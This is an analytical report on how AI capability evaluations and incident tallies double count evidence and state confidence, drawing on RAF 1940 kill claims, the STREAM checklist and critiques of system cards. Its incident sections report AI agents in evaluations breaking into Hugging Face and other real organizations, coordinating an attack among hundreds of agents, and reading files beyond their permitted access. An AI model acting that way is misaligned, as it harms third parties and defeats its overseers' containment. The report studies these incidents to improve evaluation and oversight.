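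Several national institutes may test the same model, as the British and American institutes did in their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each can list the model among those it has evaluated, but adding their totals would count it twice. A joint report is also a single assessment, so it does not show that two institutes reached the same result separately.

Institutes that test a model separately may disagree, since they may have received different versions and, as Raconteur notes, institutes in different countries use different assessments. A majority vote would be a poor way to settle the entry, as it was for the intelligence agencies' views on COVID-19. If one institute sees a model complete a dangerous task and two others see it fail, the entry should report the demonstrated ability, the conditions of the first institute's test, and the two failures.

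### One breach and several reports

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. On August 26, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the breach. Multiple reports are useful because one investigator may catch what another missed, but a database that logged every disclosure separately would have at least four entries for one breach.

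METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the evaluation and about 700 joined the attack. A tally of attacks should have one entry, because the agents worked together against one target. The share that joined, 58%, would be a shaky estimate of how readily such agents take part in an attack, because agents that talk to each other don't make independent choices. If a few persuaded the rest, the effective sample size could be close to one.

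Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. These should count as three victims, but they might count as only one safety failure if the same wrong setting let all three models out. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident from Anthropic in September, and whether it counts as a separate safety failure also depends on its cause.

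Double counting can also happen across companies, because developers hire some of the same outside evaluators. Suppose two laboratories each disclose that a model escaped from a test, and both tests ran on a network that one contractor had set up badly. The incidents would be good evidence of a problem with that contractor's network, but much weaker evidence that laboratories in general can't contain their models. To help readers identify shared causes, an incident list needs to record who built the test environment, who ran it, which barrier failed and when. Without those details, readers know only that the number of separate causes is between one and the number of incidents.

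The number of causes matters because companies revise their judgments after such disclosures. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations. Four unrelated failures would justify a larger revision than four failures caused by the same setting.

Incident tallies also need a minimum severity. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but a simple count gives it the same weight as the Hugging Face breach.

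### The RAF's claims for September 15, 1940

On September 15, 1940, the Royal Air Force (RAF) fought two large German raids on London, and Britain announced that it had destroyed 185 aircraft. The historian Alfred Price puts the German losses at 56. The RAF Museum's *15 September 1940* (2015) gives 174 reported destroyed at the time and a later estimate of 60 lost, while the museum's *Citizen Airman 2* gives 183 and 56. Price explains part of the difference in the claims, since the first total was 175 and rose to 185 a couple of days later. By any of these figures, the RAF claimed about three times as many aircraft as Germany lost.

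The RAF had a clear rule for classifying pilots' reports of attacks on enemy aircraft. According to Hansard (1940), the record of debates in Parliament, an aircraft counted as "Certainly Destroyed" only if someone had seen it hit the ground or sea, break up in the air or go down in flames. The other two categories were "Probably Destroyed" and "Damaged", and the ministry published only the first category. Intelligence officers questioned the pilots, and the air minister was confident that the pilots' reports erred on the low side.

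The rule did not stop several pilots from claiming the same aircraft. Price found that nine pilots from five squadrons had each claimed one Dornier bomber that crashed beside Victoria Station. All nine claims could meet the definition of "Certainly Destroyed", since the bomber had crashed. Each squadron's intelligence officer approved that squadron's claims, and headquarters logged nine victories. Two officers there had to collate the day's claims in time for the BBC's nine o'clock news, and the RAF had neither time nor staff to investigate them.

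Combining totals from different services may have added more duplicates. Pen and Sword's *WWII* splits the 185 into 176 aircraft credited to fighters and at least nine credited to anti-aircraft guns. Price found no hard evidence that guns alone brought down any German aircraft that day, although guns and fighters together brought down at least four.

Hugh Dowding, who commanded the fighters, knew that two pilots might unknowingly fire at the same aircraft. In a despatch published in The London Gazette (1946), he argued that uncounted losses could fairly balance the resulting double counts, because some aircraft recorded as probably destroyed or damaged never got home. He thought the totals were "perhaps not far out".

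The government's corrected figures in Hansard, based on German records, show that 1,733 German aircraft were destroyed in the whole Battle of Britain, compared with 2,692 claimed. The size of the error varied. In the quiet opening phase, the RAF claimed 188 aircraft and the Germans lost 192. Between September 7 and 30, when large forces were in the air, the RAF claimed 846 and the Germans lost 435. In October it claimed too few, 260 against 325. Dividing every claim by a standard factor would therefore have made some totals less accurate. The same would be true of a tally of dangerous AI capabilities if duplicates are concentrated among the few models that everyone tests.

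Duplicates also distorted comparisons between units. The "Big Wing", a group of five squadrons that flew together, claimed to have destroyed 52 aircraft on September 15, or 28% of the British total. Price could confirm only five, plus two shared with other fighters. He writes that such claims led people to overrate the Big Wing's tactics for many years. Comparing AI evaluators by the number of dangerous capabilities they have found could mislead in a similar way, because an evaluator that tests the same popular models as everyone else could report many capabilities that others also found.

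National totals had the same weakness. When a member of Parliament asked how many aircraft Polish airmen had destroyed, the minister replied that the records did not show pilots' nationality and gave the number the Polish airmen had claimed, 203 (Hansard, 1947). Without nationality records, nobody could simply replace that figure with the Polish pilots' share of the actual losses.

### Does a precaution count as crossing the threshold?

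Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, need a status rule to decide which bets won. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025, several markets had questions about ASL-3, but their rules did not settle how to treat a precautionary use of those protections.

The creator of the question *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* planned to resolve it as "yes" the next morning because Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 standards. Another user objected that the company had specifically not claimed that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model, and the creator agreed that this was an important consideration.

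*The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* was a prediction market on whether the first such model would qualify because of misuse risks rather than the risks of a model acting on its own. At one point traders put the chance at 90%. The rules required a clear public disclosure that Anthropic had trained a model and "found it to qualify". That wording favors waiting for a finding, but the market's creator called the case of Opus 4 "a bit dicey" before deciding that it did not settle the question.

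A vague rule also makes the price hard to interpret before the event. Suppose traders see a 30% chance that a company will find that its model has crossed a threshold, and a 40% chance that it will only take precautions. If they think the market's creator is equally likely to count precautions as a "yes" or a "no", they should price "yes" at 50% (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5). Anyone who read that price as the chance of a confirmed capability would overestimate the chance by 20 percentage points.

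The creator of the misuse question later planned to count Claude Opus 4.5, which seemed to qualify much more clearly than earlier models because Anthropic wrote in its system card that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". That statement is firmer than the one about Opus 4, but it still reports a decision about safeguards, and a company could make that decision about a model it only suspected of having a dangerous capability.

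## How well do published AI evaluation reports state their confidence?

Developers' reports from 2025 usually gave test scores but often left out the margin of error. None of three leading reports stated which results would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI's 2026 system cards better explain what each test can show, but readers still can't tell which combination of results would have changed the company's decision.

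### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on benchmarks of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Its eight authors, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and the research group GovAI, consulted 23 outside experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, the test's design and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for giving most of the further detail the checklist asks for.

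Five criteria bear most directly on confidence.

| Subject | Minimum | Further detail for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What a score can show | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the ability is present or absent | Which scores would do so, why, and whether the testers chose them before the test |
| Statistical uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs |
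| Conclusion | The overall finding and how it affected decisions | How much each test and other evidence contributed |
| What would change the conclusion | The results that would have led to a different finding | Whether the developer registered them in advance |
| Doubt and disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disagreements arose | What they were and how the developer handled them |

The first criterion matters because a test can be good evidence in only one direction. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates average 60%. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score, even 80%, is only weak evidence that the model has the skill.

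The criterion on statistical uncertainty allows intervals that are too narrow. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% over ten full runs of a test, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone would produce about that interval (a standard deviation of 8.2 points, divided by √10 and doubled), so the interval describes how the model would average on the same questions. If the test had 48 questions and the model got each one either always right or always wrong, the choice of questions would add a margin of about 14 points either way. McCaslin and colleagues generally let evaluators choose the measure of uncertainty, so a developer could probably report the narrow interval and still earn full credit.

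STREAM grades reporting, not the quality of the tests. A report can earn full marks for a poor test if it includes enough information for readers to see that the test is poor. It can also earn full marks without estimating how likely the model is to have crossed a threshold. Saying "we cannot rule out" that it has would be enough if the developer explained its evidence and described any disagreements.

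### Three passes out of five

None of STREAM's criteria covers overlap between tests. Some of the information it requires would help a reader detect overlap, such as who designed each test and which AI model graded it. But the reader would have to compare the entries, and two tests by different teams can still share questions.

The omission matters most when a developer decides by counting tests. McCaslin and colleagues accept a rule such as "the model has crossed the threshold if it reaches the warning score on three of five tests", as long as the report states the rule. Suppose a model lacks the ability, and each test has a 20% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly finding that the model has crossed the threshold is about 6%. If three of the tests share their questions and always agree, those three decide the outcome, and the chance rises to 20%.

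Overlap between tests can also lead a developer to miss a real danger. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting an ability that the model has, five independent tests miss it about 6% of the time under the same rule. If three of the five always agree, the miss rate rises to 20%. A report could state its rule clearly and readers would still not know which error rate applied.

### The reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

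Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two analysts graded each criterion separately, and then all three researchers discussed the grades. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

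The comparison has 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for an automatic grader. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met 8. But the reports did much worse on individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

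All three companies used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. Google gave a confidence interval for its model but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Readers need both to know whether a model outperforms experts.

When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favors the model, because the experts had to select every correct answer while the model had to pick only one.

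The same difference in format affected OpenAI's results. In its report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a confidence interval around each 59% would not have shown readers that the test might be too easy to separate the two models.

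No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, so other companies' reports from that period were probably less informative. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

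### What has changed in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI now publishes more about how it interprets its scores. Reed and colleagues noted in 2025 that the company already set indicative thresholds internally, and urged it to share them more publicly. The GPT-6 Astra card gives these thresholds for biology, and the GPT-6.2 card also marks which tests are relevant to a threshold.

The Astra card also gives two scores for the 60-question biology test, 63% and 90%, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. Chance error alone gives 95% confidence intervals of about 51% to 74% for the first score and 80% to 95% for the second, so the treatment of refusals matters more than chance. Readers would not have seen this larger source of doubt if OpenAI had published only one of the scores, even with its interval.

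How the results combine is still unclear. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, but outsiders can't tell what exceeding only two would have meant, because OpenAI relies on holistic judgment. Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 is unclear in the same way, as thezvi pointed out.

Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons for using holistic judgment, because experts disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. They suggest that a developer publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, and revise the set if new information arrives. The developer would not have to follow a formula, but it would have to explain any departure from what it had published.

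### Do the results support the companies' conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly did not justify their conclusions about safety. In his view, the models often performed well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the companies usually didn't explain why the results still indicated safety.

Stein-Perlman's clearest example is OpenAI's biology evaluation of o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't do so yet. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did well on the first, which OpenAI said was close to becoming too easy to be useful, and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these scores suggested that o3 could already give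 novices this help, and certainly didn't rule it out. OpenAI did not explain how it had reached the opposite conclusion or what would have changed its mind.

OpenAI could still have been right, since a model can do well on written tests and be of little help in a laboratory. But in that case the four tests could not show that the ability was absent, so the conclusion had to rest on other evidence, and readers needed to know what it was.

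He found similar gaps elsewhere. OpenAI said that its models did not succeed often enough on professional-level security exercises to be dangerous, but it did not say what success rate would be dangerous. One of the models, Deep Research, had solved 70%. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be above a threshold. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research skill, then revised it to about 0.72 to allow for several attempts.

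One reader replied that demanding standards for declaring a model dangerous are probably justified, because real work requires long-term memory and learning on the job, and the tests don't. This is a reasonable defense of the companies' conclusions, but the companies should still have explained them, and the same reader agreed that Anthropic's lack of openness about its reasoning was a problem. High scores are less alarming when the tests leave out something important, but they still aren't evidence of safety, so the danger remains "not ruled out".

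Another reader objected that the argument was circular, since someone has to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman's main request does not depend on that decision. He wanted companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and state what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, but conceded that better elicitation would take more resources.

### Can a majority of employees rule out a capability?

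In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticized the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy, so the company relied on a survey of its employees to judge whether the model had crossed its threshold. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic would consider the model below the threshold if a majority thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it sped up work less than threefold.

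Greenblatt objected that a minority opinion among employees could be strong evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of them thought the model could do the job, there would be a substantial chance that it could. The rule would still treat the question as settled.

Whether he is right depends on how often employees say yes about a model that can't do the job. Suppose Anthropic surveys 20 people and five say yes. If the model has the ability, each person has a 40% chance of saying yes, since it is hard to judge. If it lacks the ability, the chance is 5%. Assuming the answers are independent, the weight of the result is:

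(0.40/0.05)⁵ × (0.60/0.95)¹⁵ ≈ 33

Someone who started at 10% should move to about 79%, even though three quarters of the employees said no. But if 20% of employees would say yes about a model that lacks the ability, the likelihood ratio is about 0.4, and the survey becomes mild evidence against the ability. Anthropic could estimate this false-positive rate by asking the same question about older models.

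The calculation also treats the employees' answers as independent, although colleagues discuss models with each other and often use them for similar work. If the 20 answers carried only as much information as four independent ones, with one yes and three noes, the weight would fall from 33 to about 2. The probability would then rise from 10% to about 18%. This is a much smaller rise than a weight of 33 would give, but 18% is still far too high to rule out the ability.

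Greenblatt mostly agreed with Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4.5, partly because of evidence from outside the system card, such as METR's measurements and the model's similarity to earlier ones. He wrote that he would have been much less sure with the card alone. He noted that Anthropic gave no threshold for its cyber tests, and that the model came extremely close to the threshold in a written biology trial. He still thought Anthropic was probably evaluating capabilities better than its competitors.

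He suggested that Anthropic give employees more than a week or two with the model before surveying them, publish the exact questions, and lower the share of yes answers that would cause concern. If careful evaluation had become too difficult, he thought it would be fairly reasonable for the company to say so and give its best guess, without claiming to provide assurance.

### An audit of 5,816 models

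Weak reporting is common across AI benchmarks. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that collects published results and flags missing information. They applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, according to their abstract (101,955 results in the main text). Most of the benchmarks are general, so the findings describe the field as a whole more than dangerous-capability evaluations.

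At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the randomness of the model's output, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Both developers and outsiders had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

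The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues looked for, equivalent to three of 28 fields. This figure is low partly because the database has gaps. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record describing their design and purpose, so the median benchmark lacked one, even if its designers had published that information elsewhere.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so most published scores have no second result that could expose a mistake. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Others may come from different evaluation settings, which readers often can't check because nobody recorded them.

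The system also deals with a simple source of double counting. One model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and a database that treats these as three models can record one score three times. Ghosh and colleagues match the names and trace each score to a particular part of a benchmark. For example, they traced a headline score of 99.4% on "MATH" to the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

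### How much should developers keep private?

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, since a report on what a model can do with biology could draw attention to a method of attack or help someone carry it out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore recommends three levels of disclosure for biology evaluations:

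- **Public:** the research question, general methods, main results, example tasks without hazardous details, and the study's limitations
- **Trusted experts and governments:** complete threat scenarios, detailed methods, and detailed interpretation of the results
- **The developer and others who need to act:** specific weaknesses in a model, and private data

Most of what readers need to judge statistical confidence belongs at the public level. The Forum's list of limitations includes low statistical power and doubts about whether results apply more widely. The Forum also recommends publishing an example question with hazardous parts removed, so secrecy doesn't adequately explain why none of the three 2025 reports included one.

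STREAM asks developers to explain publicly how their evidence led to their conclusion, but the Forum advises sharing the detailed explanation only with trusted experts. A developer can often satisfy both by publishing the structure of the argument without the hazardous content. For example, "The model failed at a step that every known route requires" gives a reason for the conclusion without naming the step.

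How much developers should disclose about elicitation is harder to settle. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their methods, but others feared that attackers would copy them. The Forum suggests that developers might at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, though this is weak evidence of quality because a team can spend many hours on a poor approach. McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent party see the sensitive details and state publicly whether the work followed good practice.

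Some experts believe, with good reason, that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Outside reviewers may be the only people who notice if the claim is false, and the results reveal little that an attacker could use if it is true. When a model has crossed a threshold, the details are more dangerous and the developer has already accepted the need for safeguards, so there is a better case for publishing only the overall finding.

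### Outside evaluators and national institutes

SecureBio, which tests models for biology risks before their release, follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. If it thinks its access was too limited, it says so in its public report. It accepts payment for some assessments but never makes the payment depend on the results.

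Under SecureBio's rules, developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't use this to hide poor results. SecureBio also tells readers whether anything it removed materially affects its conclusions. This is useful in any report with omissions, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a deletion was harmless or removed the main reason for doubt.

SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private and compares scores on them with scores on the rest, which can reveal leaks. It reports only summary scores so that developers can't train a model to pass particular questions. Outsiders therefore can't check its results on individual questions for linked errors, but SecureBio could calculate and publish the effective sample size itself.

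It publishes its own assessments alongside the developers' reports so that its findings don't appear out of context. Such an assessment can correct a misleading summary, but it doesn't add a second result.

National institutes give similar advice and emphasize statistics more. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluators, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It defines the interval as the range of scores to expect with a different set of similar questions. Reporting only the variation between runs on the same questions would therefore not follow this advice.

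In the network's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers has an overlapping interval, so it may be no better. That conclusion is right, but overlap is only a rough guide to whether two models differ. A model with 93 correct answers has an interval of 86% to 97%, which also overlaps the first. Yet if these two models were equally good and had answered separate sets of 100 questions, their scores would differ by ten points or more only about 3% of the time.

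The AAIMES Network also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, explain how people checked any automatic grading, and warn readers when a test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. Like STREAM, it does not ask them to rate their confidence in the overall conclusion or to say which of their tests overlap.

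## How can a report state graded confidence and avoid double counting?

A report can state graded confidence by giving each claim its own status, likelihood and level of confidence. It can avoid double counting by grouping tests that could share an error and counting each group as roughly one piece of evidence.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model seriously helps people without security training break into computer networks. Its capability threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate against a defended office network. The summary of its report reads, "The model showed dangerous capability on 7 of 9 tests."

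### Sorting nine tests into four groups

The nine tests form four groups of evidence. Five are quizzes that draw on the same pool of questions, and two are exercises on the same simulated network. The other two are an assessment by six security specialists and an uplift trial with 40 novices, and each forms its own group.

The model passed all five quizzes and both exercises, so the seven passes come from only two groups. Reporting only "7 of 9" would leave this out, along with the fact that the model did not pass the expert assessment or the trial, which come closest to the harm that the threshold describes.

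To combine the groups, the testers estimate how many times more or less likely each result is if the model meets the threshold than if it doesn't.

| Group | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Five quizzes, one question pool | Passed all five | 2 |
| Two exercises, one simulated network | Broke in on 6 of 10 attempts at one and 5 of 10 at the other | 3 |
| Expert assessment | Median usefulness 2 out of 5, with a pass mark of 3 | 0.5 |
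| Uplift trial | 5 of 20 novices succeeded with the model and 3 of 20 without it | 1.2 |

The first three weights are judgments. The quizzes get a low weight because many models that would be no help to a novice can pass them. The testers can calculate the trial's weight if they assume that novices succeed 15% of the time without the model or with a useless one, and 35% of the time with a model exactly at the threshold. The weight of 5 successes and 15 failures is then:

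(0.35/0.15)⁵ × (0.65/0.85)¹⁵ ≈ 1.2

The original report counted the trial as a negative result because the difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. But the result is slightly more likely if the model meets the threshold than if it doesn't, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

Suppose that before testing, the developer thought the model had a 10% chance of meeting the threshold, or odds of 1 to 9. The four weights multiply to 3.6, which raises the probability to 29%. If the developer had counted every quiz and exercise separately, the combined weight would have been 2⁵ × 3² × 0.5 × 1.2, or about 173, and the probability would have been 95%.

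The 29% figure is rough. Starting from 5% instead of 10% would give 16%, and raising the weights of the quizzes and exercises to 3 and 4 would give 44%. The developer should therefore publish "about 30%" with a range of 15% to 45%.

### The corrected findings table

The original summary used "dangerous capability" for two different claims. The exercises demonstrated that the model can break into a simulated network by itself. The developer only suspects that the model can help novices, which is the capability the threshold covers. The quiz results don't need a separate finding, because answering questions about security is not a dangerous ability.

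| | Simulated network | Help for novices |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact claim** | The model can break into one simulated office network without human help | The model raises novices' success rate against a defended office network by at least 20 percentage points |
| **Status** | Demonstrated, but not what the threshold requires | Suspected |
| **Likelihood** | Almost certain (95–99%) | About 30% (range 15–45%) |
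| **Confidence** | High, because testers read the logs of all 11 successful attempts and found no cheating | Low, because the trial was small and three of the four weights are judgments |
| **Groups of evidence** | One: two exercises on the same network | Four: quizzes, exercises, expert assessment and trial |
| **Conditions tested** | 10 attempts at each exercise, refusals removed, nobody defending the network | In the trial: 40 novices, two days each, refusals removed, a defended network |
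| **What would change the judgment** | Evidence that the model found a leaked solution | A trial with about 75 novices in each group |

The row on conditions has a similar purpose to Jo and Wilson's proposed Evaluation Card, on which evaluators record and justify the assumptions behind a score. One common assumption is that wording doesn't matter, since benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question.

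The last row gives a specific number because a general call for more research would not help anyone plan. With about 75 novices in each group, a trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 15% to 35%. If 15% succeeded in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference would extend to about 11 percentage points, and the developer could judge that the model was below the threshold under those conditions.

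A busy reader needs a two-sentence summary: "The model can break into a simulated office network, and there is about a 30% chance that it also gives novices enough help to meet our threshold. We have low confidence in that estimate because our only trial with novices was too small to be conclusive."

The summary gives the 30% chance that the model is dangerous rather than the 70% chance that it isn't. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend this framing because people may take more risks when they read the reassuring version. The paper's example is that patients are more likely to accept a drug when they hear it has a 90% chance of causing no side effects than when they hear it has a 10% chance of causing them.

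### Keeping the decision separate

The report should state the developer's decision about safeguards separately and give the rule behind it, for example: "We apply the threshold's safeguards when the likelihood is 5% or more, and restrict the model to vetted users when it is 50% or more. We are therefore applying the safeguards, and will review them after the larger trial."

The developer might choose 5% because it thinks the harm would be 20 times as large as the cost of the safeguards. It can start the precaution even if it believes the model probably lacks the ability. Both ends of its range, 15% and 45%, lead to the same decision, so it doesn't need to wait for a more confident estimate. If the range reached 60%, the larger trial would be more urgent because it could show that the developer should restrict the model to vetted users.

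Risk management standards make a similar separation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk analysis as estimating likelihood and consequences, and risk evaluation as deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Organizations set the criteria for that decision at the planning stage. Otherwise, a developer could see an estimate of 30% and then set the limit at 35% so that the risk counts as acceptable.

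Because the two statements are separate, the developer can change one without changing the other. If the safeguards become cheaper, the developer can apply them at a likelihood of 2% without implying that the model has become more dangerous. If the larger trial lowers the estimated likelihood to 3%, the developer can lift the safeguards without retracting a claim to have confirmed the capability.

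### How Assurance 2.0 assigns confidence

More elaborate methods also depend on judgments like the weights in the example. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a method for building and checking safety cases. Its users first build an argument that leads from evidence to a safety claim in logically valid steps. Many steps have a "side-claim", a condition that must hold for the step to work. The users then search for "defeaters", doubts or objections that could undermine the argument. They refute each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or record it as a residual doubt whose risk they accept. They assign numerical confidence only to an argument that passes this process.

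Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within another day.

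For illustration, they gave these claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% on the available evidence. They gave the claims' side-claims 80%, 90% and 70%, and a further side-claim, that the three steps follow one another without delay, 80%. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives 17%. A more cautious rule adds up the doubts (100% minus each probability), which total 150% and leave no guaranteed confidence in the argument. To reach 95% under either rule, all seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%.

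A defeater for the monitoring claim is that attackers sometimes exploit flaws for weeks before anyone notices. Barrett and colleagues assume that the developer has reduced this to a minor doubt about the speed of detection. Someone must then judge the remaining risk and explicitly accept it, which is difficult because nobody can estimate the harm from a type of attack that has never been seen.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, classify residual doubts by risk. Under their scheme, developers must fix significant doubts, not just record them. They can accept minor doubts only in limited numbers, since ten might be tolerable but a hundred might not be. This is more informative than a measure described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), which counts how many of the total doubts have been resolved. A score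 of seven out of nine would have the same weakness as "7 of 9 tests", because the two unresolved doubts could be the most serious.

### Where the numbers come from

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to obtain probabilities. They had a panel of 50 instances of the AI model GPT-4o-mini, assigned to 40 expert roles, revise their forecasts over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the predicted events happened. The panel then assigned a 67% probability to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down.

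Ten runs of the panel gave similar answers to that question, with a standard deviation of 6 points. But the 50 "experts" were all the same model, so their agreement could reflect a shared error, just as five quizzes drawn from one question pool can share a flaw. Good calibration on general forecasting questions also doesn't show that the panel can judge arguments about AI safety.

Combining the numbers is disputed too. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. Both rules give very low figures for large arguments and take little account of how the parts fit together. They now choose a formula according to how the claims are related. With three claims at 90%, 85% and 80%, the choice makes a large difference:

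| Relationship between the claims | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they are related (worst case) | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| They support the same conclusion and overlap completely | 90% |
| They support the same conclusion and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby consider multiplication correct for the seven-day shutdown because each step depends on the one before. Whether it is correct for the five quizzes in the invented report depends on how much the quizzes overlap. If each quiz removed half the doubt about a claim, five independent quizzes would leave about 3% of it (0.5⁵), while five copies of one quiz would leave half. Testers can't calculate which case applies, so they have to find out where the questions came from.

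The effort of quantifying confidence may be manageable. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that three such methods would take 13 to 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. They assumed the time per decision instead of measuring it, so the real figure could be much higher.

The value of the resulting numbers is less clear. Outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that weighing the evidence numerically made the reviewers examine it from several angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". Developers can therefore get much of the benefit by writing down side-claims, objections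 and residual doubts. They should treat a combined probability as a rough check on their reasoning.

### Scoring past judgments

Developers can test their estimates by logging them and checking them later. Each entry needs the exact claim, the model version, the probability, the evidence that will settle the question, and the date that evidence is due. The hypothetical developer could list its larger trial as the evidence and June 30 as the date. It should score the estimate on whether the model has the ability, not on whether an attack happens, because its safeguards may prevent an attack.

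Lower Brier scores are better. The estimate of 30% scores 0.49 (0.7²) if the trial shows that the model meets the threshold, and 0.09 (0.3²) if it shows that the model doesn't.

Suppose the developer has settled 20 claims:

| Stated probability | Number of claims | Proved true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 0.21 |

The estimates of 70% were well calibrated. The estimates of 10% look too low, although even if 10% were correct, three or more of ten such claims would prove true about 7% of the time. Six or more of 20 would do so only about 1% of the time. These calculations assume independent outcomes. If the three surprises concerned three versions of one model, the developer may have counted one mistake three times.

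Calibration alone is not enough. Half of the 20 claims proved true, so a developer that wrote 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Its average score would have been 0.25, compared with 0.23 for the developer in the table.

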